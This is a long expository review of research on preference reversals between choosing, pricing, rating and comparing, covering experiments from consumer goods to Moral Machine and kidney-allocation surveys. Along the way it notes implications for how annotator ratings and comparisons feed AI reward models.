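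A value can be hard to judge even when its units are familiar. A traveller knows what $50 is, but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in a country she has never visited. In a well-known survey about migrating birds that die in uncovered oil ponds, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. According to Hsee and colleagues, the amounts were similar because each person saw only one of the three numbers of birds and had no way of knowing whether it was large.

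The most convincing test of the hypothesis changed what people knew but kept the options the same. In it, 202 students priced two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some read that most machines on the market had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%.

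| Information about distortion | How students saw the machines | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Together | $228 | $204 |
| None | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Range on the market | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the prices reversed. Adding one sentence about the market prevented the reversal, even though students in separate evaluation still saw only one machine. They had lacked a way to tell whether a rating was good, and showing them a second machine is only one way to provide that. If the same holds for AI training data, developers could make ratings agree more closely with comparisons by showing annotators examples of very good and very bad answers before they rate anything.

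Judging written answers is more like judging lectures than judging CD changers. In a series of teaching studies, students rated expressive lecturers who said little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested in 1984 that students could judge a lecturer's expressiveness without a direct comparison, because they had heard many lecturers, but had no such standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that their ratings would reflect the content better if they compared a full lecture with a thin one.

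By the same reasoning, an annotator can tell from a single chatbot answer whether it is polite and neatly laid out, but may not notice a missing step until she sees another answer that includes it. Completeness would then count for more in comparisons than in ratings. In the basil example, the annotator instead preferred the shorter answer when comparing, but the hypothesis can explain that too, because she may not have known how little an adequate answer needed until she saw one in two sentences. This flexibility is a weakness, because researchers can fit the hypothesis to almost any reversal after the fact unless they measure beforehand which attributes people find hard to judge, as Hsee did with grades and programs.

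### Paying more for less

The torn cover was a drawback, so people could reasonably disagree about which dictionary was better. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) looked for cases where people valued a plainly worse option more when they judged each option on its own.

In one experiment, students imagined buying ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which left it underfilled, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which left it overflowing. Students who saw only one serving would pay an average of $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. The size of the cup doesn't change how much ice cream the buyer gets, but students who couldn't judge 7 or 8 ounces on its own seem to have judged it against the size of the cup.

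In the dinnerware experiment, students who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces would pay $32.69 for it. A larger set contained the same 24 pieces plus six more good cups, one more good saucer and nine broken pieces. Students who saw only the larger set would pay less, $23.25. Students who saw both sets would pay more for the larger one, $32.03 compared with $29.70 for the smaller.

Hsee also asked students how generous a friend had been with a farewell gift. A $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50 scored 5.63 out of 6, while a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500 scored 5.00. He ran this study only in separate evaluation.

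Hsee pointed out that nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred the worse option, because each person in separate evaluation saw only one. He also expected the effect to be weaker among people who know the goods well. An ice cream seller, for example, knows what 8 ounces is worth regardless of the cup size.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these three studies with 403 participants, after registering their plans in advance. They reported each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

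| Result | Original effect size | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf more generous than coat, judged alone | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Less ice cream priced higher, judged alone | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Smaller dinnerware set priced higher, judged alone | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| More ice cream priced higher, judged together | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Larger dinnerware set priced higher, judged together | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising part of the finding replicated in all three studies. People who saw only the lesser option valued it more highly than people who saw only the better option valued theirs, although the effect for ice cream was less than half its original size. There was weaker support for the more intuitive part, that people who see both options value the better one more. People who saw both dinnerware sets priced them almost the same, and the interval around the estimated difference, from −0.05 to 0.23, includes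 zero.

One of the replicators suggested in a 2025 SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, that the proposed mechanism may therefore be wrong. If comparing the sets lets people see that the larger one has more good pieces, they should pay more for it.

This point has some merit, but it probably sets too high a standard for the hypothesis. Seeing both sets took people from a clear preference for the smaller one to almost no preference. That shift is in the predicted direction, and the evaluability hypothesis doesn't predict how large it should be. Buyers may also dislike broken crockery for reasons that comparison doesn't change, such as the bother of sorting through it. The replication gives good reason to expect comparison to change people's relative valuations, but less reason to expect a reversal.

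### Distinction bias

In the experiments above, comparison helped people notice entries, ounces and cups they would otherwise have ignored. It can also make them attend to differences that hardly affect them. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter once they are living with only one of them.

In their first study, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. Some considered four outcomes together and predicted how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. Others considered only one.

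| Copies sold | All four outcomes together | One outcome alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who considered one outcome were miserable with no sales and happy with any, whether they had sold 80 copies or 240. Those who saw all four outcomes thought selling 80 copies was nearly as bad as selling none. Comparing the outcomes exaggerated the differences between the larger numbers and shrank the difference between selling none and selling 80, which mattered most to students who considered only one outcome. When Hsee and Zhang ran a similar study with grades from a professor instead of sales, the two groups gave almost the same answers, presumably because students don't need a comparison to know what a B means.

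Ratings of hypothetical happiness on a nine-point scale are weak evidence about experience. Students who rate four outcomes on one page may spread their answers out to show which is better. Another study in the same paper is less open to this objection. It offered students in China a choice between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those who chose on behalf of other students and were told to make them as happy as possible, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students experienced only one of the combinations, without having chosen it, and rated their happiness on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who recalled a success averaged 2.41, and those who recalled a failure averaged −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

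Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the studies with 824 online participants. They replicated the result for the poetry book, but that study relied on imagined outcomes. In the other study, people read lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. Those who compared the lists in the original study expected length to matter more than it did, but Anvari and colleagues did not find this consistently. They did not repeat the study with chocolate.

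If distinction bias affects AI feedback, annotators comparing two good answers could strongly prefer one because of a difference that a user reading only one answer would never notice.

### Attributes people think they should ignore

When two options differ in two ways, a preference reversal can't show which attribute changed in importance. In the neighbours' dispute, people who saw both settlements may have given more weight to their own $600, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts, or less weight to the neighbour's $800.

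Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni favoured a motivational explanation in 1998. They argued that people want to be treated equally but think they should take the larger payment, and that comparing the options makes it harder to do what they want. Hsee and colleagues found this plausible for disputes about money and fairness, but objected that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute people want to consider and which they think they should. They also objected that the theory doesn't explain why information about distortion removed the reversal for CD changers.

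Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, tested a similar idea with options that differed in only one respect. They distinguished evaluability from justifiability, which is whether people believe they ought to base a decision on an attribute. The number of programs a candidate has written is a proper reason for hiring her but hard to judge alone, so Li and Hsee predicted that it would matter more in joint evaluation. Whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination is obvious, but most people think it shouldn't affect the decision. They predicted that this would matter more when people judge one candidate alone. Their four experiments supported both predictions. One took place in a natural setting, and another varied evaluability and justifiability independently.

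Evaluability alone can't explain the result for minority status. The idea is that comparison helps more with hard attributes than with easy ones, which doesn't explain why an easy attribute's own effect would shrink. Justifiability can't replace evaluability either, because sound quality is a good reason to prefer one CD changer over another, and students still neglected it until they knew the range. Evaluability and justifiability seem to be separate causes that can produce the same kind of reversal.

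They also lead to different expectations about AI feedback. An annotator notices at once when an answer flatters her, and she would probably be embarrassed to say she chose it for that reason. Justifiability therefore implies that flattery should help an answer more when it is rated alone than when it is compared with another. Showing the annotator examples of good and bad answers would not correct this if she already recognises the flattery.

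### The cause of the reversals between bets

The programmer study shows that changing the comparison is enough to reverse people's preferences. Nowlis and Simonson found in 1997 that changing the scale is also enough. They showed two groups several products together and asked one group to choose and the other to rate how likely they were to buy each product. People who chose tended to favour cheaper products from lesser brands, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated tended to favour more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. NVIDIA's annotators were in a similar position, because they saw both responses while they rated and ranked them.

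Neither result shows whether the response scale or the evaluation mode causes the reversals in the gambling experiments, where both change. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, tried to separate the two. In two experiments, people either chose bets to play or named minimum selling prices, and they judged the bets either in pairs or separately. They preferred the safer bets when judging in pairs and the long shots when judging separately, whether they were choosing or pricing. The classic reversal disappeared when the evaluation mode was held constant, and Schmeltzer and colleagues concluded that preferences depended on whether people could compare the bets, regardless of the response scale.

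If that claim is right, much of the argument for scale compatibility fails. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Slovic and colleagues' study of delayed payments, in which ratings of one payment at a time mostly agreed with side-by-side choices.

The two results would be consistent if people found the probability of winning a bet, unlike a payment or a waiting time, hard to judge alone. Someone pricing a bet by itself would then rely on the prize, which is bigger for the long shot. But Hsee and colleagues, discussing experiments by Fox and Tversky, saw no reason to think that people find probabilities especially hard to evaluate alone. In those experiments, preferences between two bets with different chances of winning did not reverse when people judged the bets separately.

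Later experiments showed people a second bet while they priced the first. Alós-Ferrer, in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, reports one experiment online and one that tracked eye movements. Participants priced a bet next to either an alternative or blank placeholders, and reversals were no less common with the alternative present. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked at the alternative only about twice on average, and each look only slightly lowered the price they put on a long shot, which may explain why any effect was small.

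Having the alternative on the screen may not be enough if people don't think about it. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2024) tested a way to make the alternative harder to ignore. Its 325 participants chose between bets and priced them in three pairs. One group had to draw each bet on paper and write down their answers as they went, so they had a record of both bets by the time they priced the second. This group chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 19.4% of pairs, compared with 13.9% in the group that kept no record. The researchers had expected the record to reduce these reversals. A distracting task between the first decision and the rest, which should have made the other bet harder to remember, had no significant effect.

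These experiments are not exact repetitions of the one by Schmeltzer and colleagues. Someone who prices two bets as a pair may deliberately keep the prices in the same order as her preference, but someone who prices one bet with another in view has no need to. That could explain why reversals vanished in the Schmeltzer experiment and persisted in the later ones. Even so, the later results make it unlikely that reversals happen mainly because people lack a comparison. People still ask too much for long shots, relative to their choices, when they can see the safer bet, as one would expect if answering in dollars draws attention to the prize.

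## Whether noise around a stable preference explains the reversals

*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2015 working paper; journal article 2017) describes an early demonstration of how much one person's answers can vary. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning some amount and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, accepting more often as the prize rose.

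Noise of this kind might also produce preference reversals, since someone who prefers the safer bet could price the long shot higher by mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that carelessness could not explain why one kind of reversal was so much more common than the other. But their argument depends on people making errors equally often when pricing and when choosing. If the error rates differ, random errors can produce far more reversals of one kind. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring such errors on one common but complex task biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

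### What a stable preference implies for one person

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, work out which answers are possible if everyone has a stable preference but reports it with errors. Suppose a lottery is worth $20 to someone. When she chooses between it and a sure amount, she acts as if it were worth $20 plus a random error, and when she prices it, she states $20 plus a different random error. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume each error is symmetric, so +$3 is as likely as −$3, but they allow the errors to be much larger in one task than in the other.

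If the sure amount is $24, she turns it down only when her error is above +$4. At least half of her errors are below that, so she takes the money at least half the time. For the same reason, her price for the lottery is below $24 at least half the time. Her chances of favouring the safer option must therefore be on the same side of one half in both tasks, though they need not be close. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3 when she chooses and $30 when she prices, she favours the sure amount 91% of the time when choosing and 55% when pricing.

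This argument requires the errors to be symmetric. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, a stable preference is compatible with any pair of chances, such as 90% in choice and 10% in pricing, so no data of this kind could count against it. They also extend the result from sure amounts to pairs of bets.

### An invented example

In an invented example, 60% of people prefer the safer of two bets and 40% prefer the long shot. Suppose everyone satisfies the condition above, and errors in choosing are independent of errors in pricing.

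| | Favour safer bet when choosing | Favour safer bet when pricing | Choose safer bet, price long shot higher | Choose long shot, price safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the safer bet (60%) | 90% | 60% | 36% | 6% |
| Prefer the long shot (40%) | 40% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 36% | 6% |

For someone who prefers the safer bet, the chance of the usual reversal is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and the chance of the opposite one is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. For someone who prefers the long shot, the chances are 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.1, which happen to be the same. Usual reversals are therefore six times as common as opposite ones, and a majority favours the safer bet in choice but the long shot in pricing, even though nobody's preference has changed.

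The example assumes, for no obvious reason, that people who prefer the safer bet make more errors when pricing and people who prefer the long shot make more errors when choosing. But the same totals can arise when noise is the same for everyone. Suppose choices are almost free of error and prices are very noisy. If 70% of people slightly prefer the safer bet, they might choose it every time but price it higher only 55% of the time. If the other 30% strongly prefer the long shot, they might never choose the safer bet and price it higher 5% of the time. Overall, the safer bet is again chosen 70% of the time and priced higher 40% of the time, with 31.5% usual reversals and 1.5% opposite ones.

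Developers usually train reward models on judgments pooled from many people. In the example, a reward fitted to everyone's choices would rank the safer bet higher, and a reward fitted to everyone's price comparisons would rank the long shot higher, even though each person has a single stable preference. A conflict between two datasets can therefore show that a single reward does not describe the whole group without showing that the method changed anyone's preferences.

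### Tests on group totals

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to two collections of experiments. One contains 323 earlier experiments, almost all on preference reversals. The other contains 424 comparisons from two recent studies that had collected choices and valuations from the same people for other purposes. The share of people favouring the safer option was higher in choice than in valuation in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer comparisons. Under the usual test, which treats any difference between the two shares as evidence against a stable preference, 56% of the results in each collection show significantly more caution in choice.

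The usual test is valid only if noise is identical in the two tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced it with three tests that allow the noise to differ, each with stronger assumptions than the last. The first assumes only that errors are symmetric. It allows the two shares to differ by up to 50 percentage points, so even the 74% and 34% in Tversky and colleagues' experiment on the causes of reversals would pass. The second also assumes that noise is unrelated to what people prefer, which allows somewhat fewer combinations. The third adds the assumption that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. Both of the group's shares must then be on the same side of one half, as an individual's must be, so the invented totals of 70% and 40% fail.

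| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments that clearly fail | Newer experiments that clearly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 3% | 0% |
| Noise also unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences also symmetric | 20% | 12% |

"Clearly" here means by a statistically significant margin at the 5% level. Under the strongest assumptions, 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the newer ones fall outside the permitted region, but many are close enough to its edge that sampling error could explain the result. In all, 80 to 90% of experiments are statistically consistent with stable preferences.

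But even a large change in preference can pass these tests. Suppose a lottery is worth $20 to the average person when she chooses and $30 when she prices it. If the experimenters offer $10 as the alternative, most people will favour the lottery in both tasks, and if they offer $40, most will favour the money in both. The majority's preference can differ between the tasks only if the offer is between $20 and $30. The tests show that group totals cannot rule out a stable preference, but they don't show that people have one.

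### Tests that link each person's answers

The newer data allow a more sensitive test because O'Donoghue and colleagues could see both the price each person gave and the choice they made. They sorted the data into 84 groupings, each combining one valuation task with choices at four or six different amounts. The groupings had an average of 815 participants each.

The idea is easiest to see in an ideal case. Suppose people value a lottery at $30 on average, and consider only those who gave exactly $30 themselves. If they must now choose between the lottery and $30, and their preferences are the same in both tasks, half should take the money. Few people are in exactly this position, so O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the result from everyone's answers with the formula

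P(choose the sure amount) = Φ(α + β₁(y − average valuation) + β₂(y − own valuation)),

where y is the sure amount and Φ converts a score into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. In the ideal case both brackets are zero, so only α remains. A positive α means that people are more cautious when choosing than when valuing, and a stable average preference requires α to be zero.

They rejected stability in 65 of the 84 groupings with this method and in 69 with a related one, or about 80%. But people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groupings and more cautious when valuing in the other half, depending on the type of question. In the ideal case, an estimated 63% of people would take a sure amount over a lottery with two possible outcomes, but only 42% would take it over a lottery with three.

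This test detects much more than the tests on totals because it compares each person's valuation with that person's own choice, and uses the size of the valuation as well as which side of an amount it falls on. But it also needs stronger assumptions. Preferences and both kinds of error must all follow bell curves, the two kinds of error must be independent, and neither can depend on what a person prefers. A rejection could mean that any of these assumptions is wrong. There is some reason to doubt the bell curves, because the valuations were lopsided, with the typical one $2.77 above the average for its grouping.

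A test with weaker assumptions also counts against a stable preference. When the sure amount is below the average valuation, fewer than half of the people who valued the lottery at about that amount should take the money, because their low valuations are probably partly due to error. But 55% took it. This test also assumes symmetry, though, so the worry about lopsided valuations remains.

The lack of an overall direction does not overturn the older finding about long shots. The newer studies mostly used price lists instead of asking participants to choose between a safer bet and a long shot and then name a selling price for each. In a price list, each row is a choice, one amount changes from row to row, and the point where a person switches sides is her valuation. Using a list can itself change the answer. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, found that people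 took more risks when a choice between a safe prize and a lottery appeared in a list than when it appeared alone.

### Repeated choices and repeated prices

Noise is easier to separate from preference when the same person answers each question several times. Loomes and Pogrebna did this with 184 participants from the University of Warwick and one pair of bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times, with other questions in between. They also chose four times between each bet and each whole-pound amount from £4 to £11. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna could estimate how much each person valued each bet. For example, someone who always chose the bet when offered £7 or less, and always chose the money when offered £8 or more, valued the bet at about £7.50.

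Participants also valued each bet directly four times. They moved a slider, which always started at zero, to the amount at which they would switch from the bet to the money. The instructions avoided the words "price", "buy" and "sell". The Becker procedure gave participants a financial reason to get the amounts right, unlike Tversky and colleagues' ordinal payoff scheme.

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values of the bets from people's choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the middle of each person's direct valuations instead, 117 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. The two methods nearly agreed on the average value of the safer bet, which was £8.18 from choices and £8.87 from direct valuations, but the long shot averaged £6.55 from choices and £18.32 from direct valuations.

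No amount of symmetric noise can produce this result. Of the 184 participants, 127 chose the safer bet all eight times. Someone who preferred the long shot would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, so almost all of these people must have preferred the safer bet when choosing. If they had the same preference when valuing and their errors were symmetric, at most about half would have given the long shot the higher median value, but 102 of them (80%) did. This calculation doesn't depend on how preferences are spread across people or on which task is noisier. Asymmetric errors that average zero can't explain the result either, because the average valuation of the long shot was almost three times what people's choices implied.

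The direct valuations were also fairly consistent. Participants valued a second long shot as well, and those who gave high values to one tended to give high values to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.92. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) But the correlation between participants' direct valuations of the main long shot and the values implied by their choices was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna concluded that valuing and choosing involve different mental processes, each fairly regular in itself, and they drew the same conclusion in their 2017 article.

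Noise still contributes to the reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna describe 100 imaginary people who are evenly split between two bets and value both at the same sum, but whose choices vary more when the long shot is one of the options. If these people also choose between each bet and a sum slightly above that value, about 12 will make circular choices in the direction of the usual reversal and about 3 in the opposite direction. Some of the circular preferences that Tversky and colleagues inferred from single choices may therefore have been errors.

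### Models of probabilistic choice

A more specific kind of noise could favour reversals in one direction. Nobody can sensibly price a bet above its prize, which is $12 for a 70% chance of $12 and $40 for a 25% chance of $40. Someone unsure of her values can therefore overprice the long shot by more than the safer bet. Blavatskyy's model of probabilistic choice, published in 2009 and developed further in 2012, describes this mathematically, and Collins and James tested it.

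In the model, the chance of choosing a bet depends on how much better it is than the minimum that both bets offer. For the two bets above, that minimum is a 25% chance of $12, worth $3 on average. The safer bet averages $8.40, which is $5.40 more than the minimum, and the long shot averages $10, which is $7 more. In the simplest version of the model, for someone who cares only about average payoffs, the chance of choosing the safer bet is 5.4 / (5.4 + 7), or 44%.

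The model treats pricing as a series of such choices between the bet and different sums of money. The chance that $12 looks better than the long shot is 9/16, so she prices the long shot above $12 about 44% of the time, and no price for the safer bet can be that high. Counting lower prices too, she prices the long shot above the safer bet about 60% of the time. The usual reversal then has a probability of 0.44 × 0.60, or 26%, and the opposite one 0.56 × 0.40, or 22%. So the model can produce many reversals, but in this example the two kinds are almost equally common.

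Collins and James gave 60 participants this pair and several others. They fitted a more flexible version of the model to each person, one that allowed for different attitudes to risk and different amounts of noise. For the pair above, it predicted 23% usual reversals and 22% opposite ones, but the participants produced 48% and 7%.

Collins and James also asked for probabilities instead of prices. Each participant started with a sum of money and named the lowest chance of winning a larger prize that she would accept in exchange. She later chose between two bets built from her answers. If she had accepted one in place of $9 and the other in place of $7, she should choose the first. On the four sets of bets where the usual reversal was possible with both methods, it occurred 43% of the time with prices and 21% with probabilities. The model predicted 20% with prices and 29% with probabilities.

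Collins and James concluded that answering in money produces most of the excess of reversals in the usual direction, and that noise accounts for the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities. Their data support the claim about money more firmly than the claim about noise. The model's prediction was far too low for prices, and closer but too high for probabilities. People also gave answers that could not be right more often when they answered in probabilities, such as saying that a less than certain chance of winning $12 was worth $12 in cash. Two methods can agree because they distort answers in similar ways.

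In the fitted models, people whose answers were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in the others. But knowing how cautious someone was in one task did not help predict how cautious they were in another, which is hard to explain if a stable attitude to risk underlies all their answers. With only 60 participants, however, this is weak evidence that people have no preference common to all the tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues, using a much larger dataset, estimate that the correlation between preferences in choice and valuation is typically at least 0.3 to 0.4.

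### Noise that pushes answers in one direction

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that errors do not systematically favour one answer. Other researchers have recently proposed that they do, and that the direction depends on the question. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, model people who find some options harder than others to compare with a price, which makes their valuations noisy in a systematic way. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, Bouchouicha and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to explain why choices in lists differ from the same choices made separately. Khaw and co-authors argue that people perceive amounts and probabilities imprecisely and adjust their bids to compensate. In their model, the size of the stakes affects attitudes to risk more when people state a dollar value than when they choose.

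If difficulty is the cause, changing the unit of the answer should change which options people find hard. The experiments in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) tested this by asking people how unsure they were of their valuations. Their average uncertainty was 56% higher for high-risk lotteries than for low-risk ones when they answered in money, but 16% lower when they answered in probabilities. People who were more unsure when valuing lotteries in money also showed more reversals, by about 16 percentage points. The same was true for delayed payments. The evidence for this link is weak, since chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time for lotteries and 4% for delayed payments. People who are unsure may also differ in other ways that cause reversals.

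Scale compatibility and the newer accounts both imply that answering in money should change how people value long shots. Scale compatibility attributes the change to extra weight on the prize, while the newer accounts attribute it to the difficulty of valuing a long shot, which produces errors mostly in one direction. If the newer accounts are right, people may have a stable preference, but averaging more prices will not reveal it because every price contains the same bias. Researchers would have to estimate the bias for each method and correct for it.

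### Data that could tell noise from a real shift

The most direct evidence would come from people who judge the same two options several times by each method. If someone favours A five times out of five when choosing and B five times out of five when rating, symmetric noise is an unlikely explanation. If her preference were stable, she would have gone against it five times in a row in one of the tasks, and symmetric noise would produce that with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Weaker tendencies take many more repetitions to detect. If she favours A 70% of the time when choosing, researchers would need her to repeat the choice about 40 times for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip, and to repeat the ratings about as often.

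Loomes and Pogrebna estimated that an ideal design would require four or five hundred choices for one pair of bets. Nobody could make that many fresh judgments of the same pair, so they settled for four repetitions of most choices. They separated the repetitions with other questions, because people who remember an earlier answer may repeat it. With so few repetitions, researchers have to combine evidence across people. They can select people who consistently choose one option and check whether more than half of them rate the other higher. They should use separate answers for the two steps, so that a single error cannot affect both.

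Annotators would also have to see both AI answers in both tasks, so that a missing comparison could not explain the difference. Even then, a consistent difference could reflect either a change in people's preferences or a bias in how they report them. A study could help distinguish the two by asking annotators how unsure they are and varying how hard the answers are to compare, because under the newer accounts, the difference should shrink when the comparison is easier.

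## Surveys of moral choices, including those meant to guide machines

People's moral judgments might be harder to sway than the prices they put on bets. This is worth checking because some researchers survey moral choices to decide how machines should behave. For example, in *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world on whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone.

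Different answers to such surveys are not always evidence against procedure invariance. People may answer the same question differently on another day because they are unsure, and they can switch to a newly added option without changing how they rank the others.

### The Moral Machine and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine website judged 13 unavoidable car accidents, each time choosing which of two groups the car should kill. The groups could differ on nine attributes at once, including age, gender, social status and the number of lives at stake. To measure how much age mattered, Awad and colleagues subtracted the share of cases in which people spared the old from the share in which they spared the young, averaging over the other attributes. The strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who crossed legally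 over those who didn't. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, objected in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that people had suggested "some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals".

Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say outright that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one attribute at a time. One group had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. A second group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% chose that. Bigman and Gray concluded that people overwhelmingly want self-driving cars to ignore gender, age and status.

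The two groups' answers are compatible. Someone who thinks cars should ignore gender, but should save women if they must discriminate, would give the majority answer in both groups. The experiment did not produce a preference reversal, because it varied the options. But it does show that researchers can't learn anything from a forced choice about an option it leaves out, however many people answer. Comparisons between chatbot answers have the same limitation when an annotator would have liked neither.

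Gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, even though the figure of 87.7% also looks like a strong preference. Even a slight preference decides the choice when nothing else distinguishes the victims, but it rarely does when their numbers and ages differ too.

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the questions. They noted that the two unequal options mentioned killing but the equal one did not, although it could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tested more neutral wording on 843 people. In that version, the equal option was for cars to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed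 the law. According to the reply, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the two groups of participants, since Bigman and Gray recruited the second group differently.

Awad and colleagues also released data from a page that visitors could open after their 13 decisions, which had a slider for each attribute with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender and fitness was equal treatment, but most people favored humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. The slider settings clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status, where respondents had tended to spare high-status people but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

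The two teams largely agree about gender, since equal treatment is the most common answer whenever people can give it. They still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider users tended to favor the young. Both groups could choose equality, so a missing option can't explain this difference. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's 13 decisions, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. The slider users had also chosen to visit the site, while Bigman and Gray's main samples were roughly representative of two countries. Because of these differences, the data can't show whether the method changed people's views about age. Awad and colleagues accepted that the two methods might measure either one stable set of preferences or different parts of an inconsistent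 set.

In another study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status. This doesn't settle the disagreement about age, because people could favor children only by also accepting discrimination by gender and status.

Surveys can also get different answers by asking about different things. Scientific American describes earlier research by three of the Moral Machine researchers, in which people thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally but said they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. A person can consistently hold both views, since one is about what is right and the other is about what she wants for herself.

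If adding an option changes how people rank the original two, their choices are harder to reconcile with a stable ranking. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines the attraction effect in moral decisions, in which adding an inferior version of one option makes the original version more popular. The size of the effect varied, partly because people disagreed about which features were better.

### The same kidney decisions on different days

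In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked people to choose which patient should get a donated kidney. They fitted a statistical model to these choices and built the resulting priorities into an algorithm that matches donors with patients. They presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their numbers in a real exchange.

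Surveys like this usually question each person once. To find out how much answers change from day to day, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, number of elderly dependents, how much they would be able to work, and weight. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

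Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each person's answers matched the choice she made most often for that pair. Among the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions, the average was above 99% for the three pairs with an obvious answer, but between 86% and 88% for the three that divided opinion. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Someone who goes against her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice, so a single survey can easily record a choice she doesn't usually make. In an earlier study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 8% to 20% of people changed their verdict when asked more than once about sacrificing some people to save others.

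Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For one of the divisive kidney pairs, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Boerstler and colleagues also used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, and scored the patients using those weights. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). This result is partly circular because the same answers helped determine the scores, but it is what one would expect from a stable preference with some noise.

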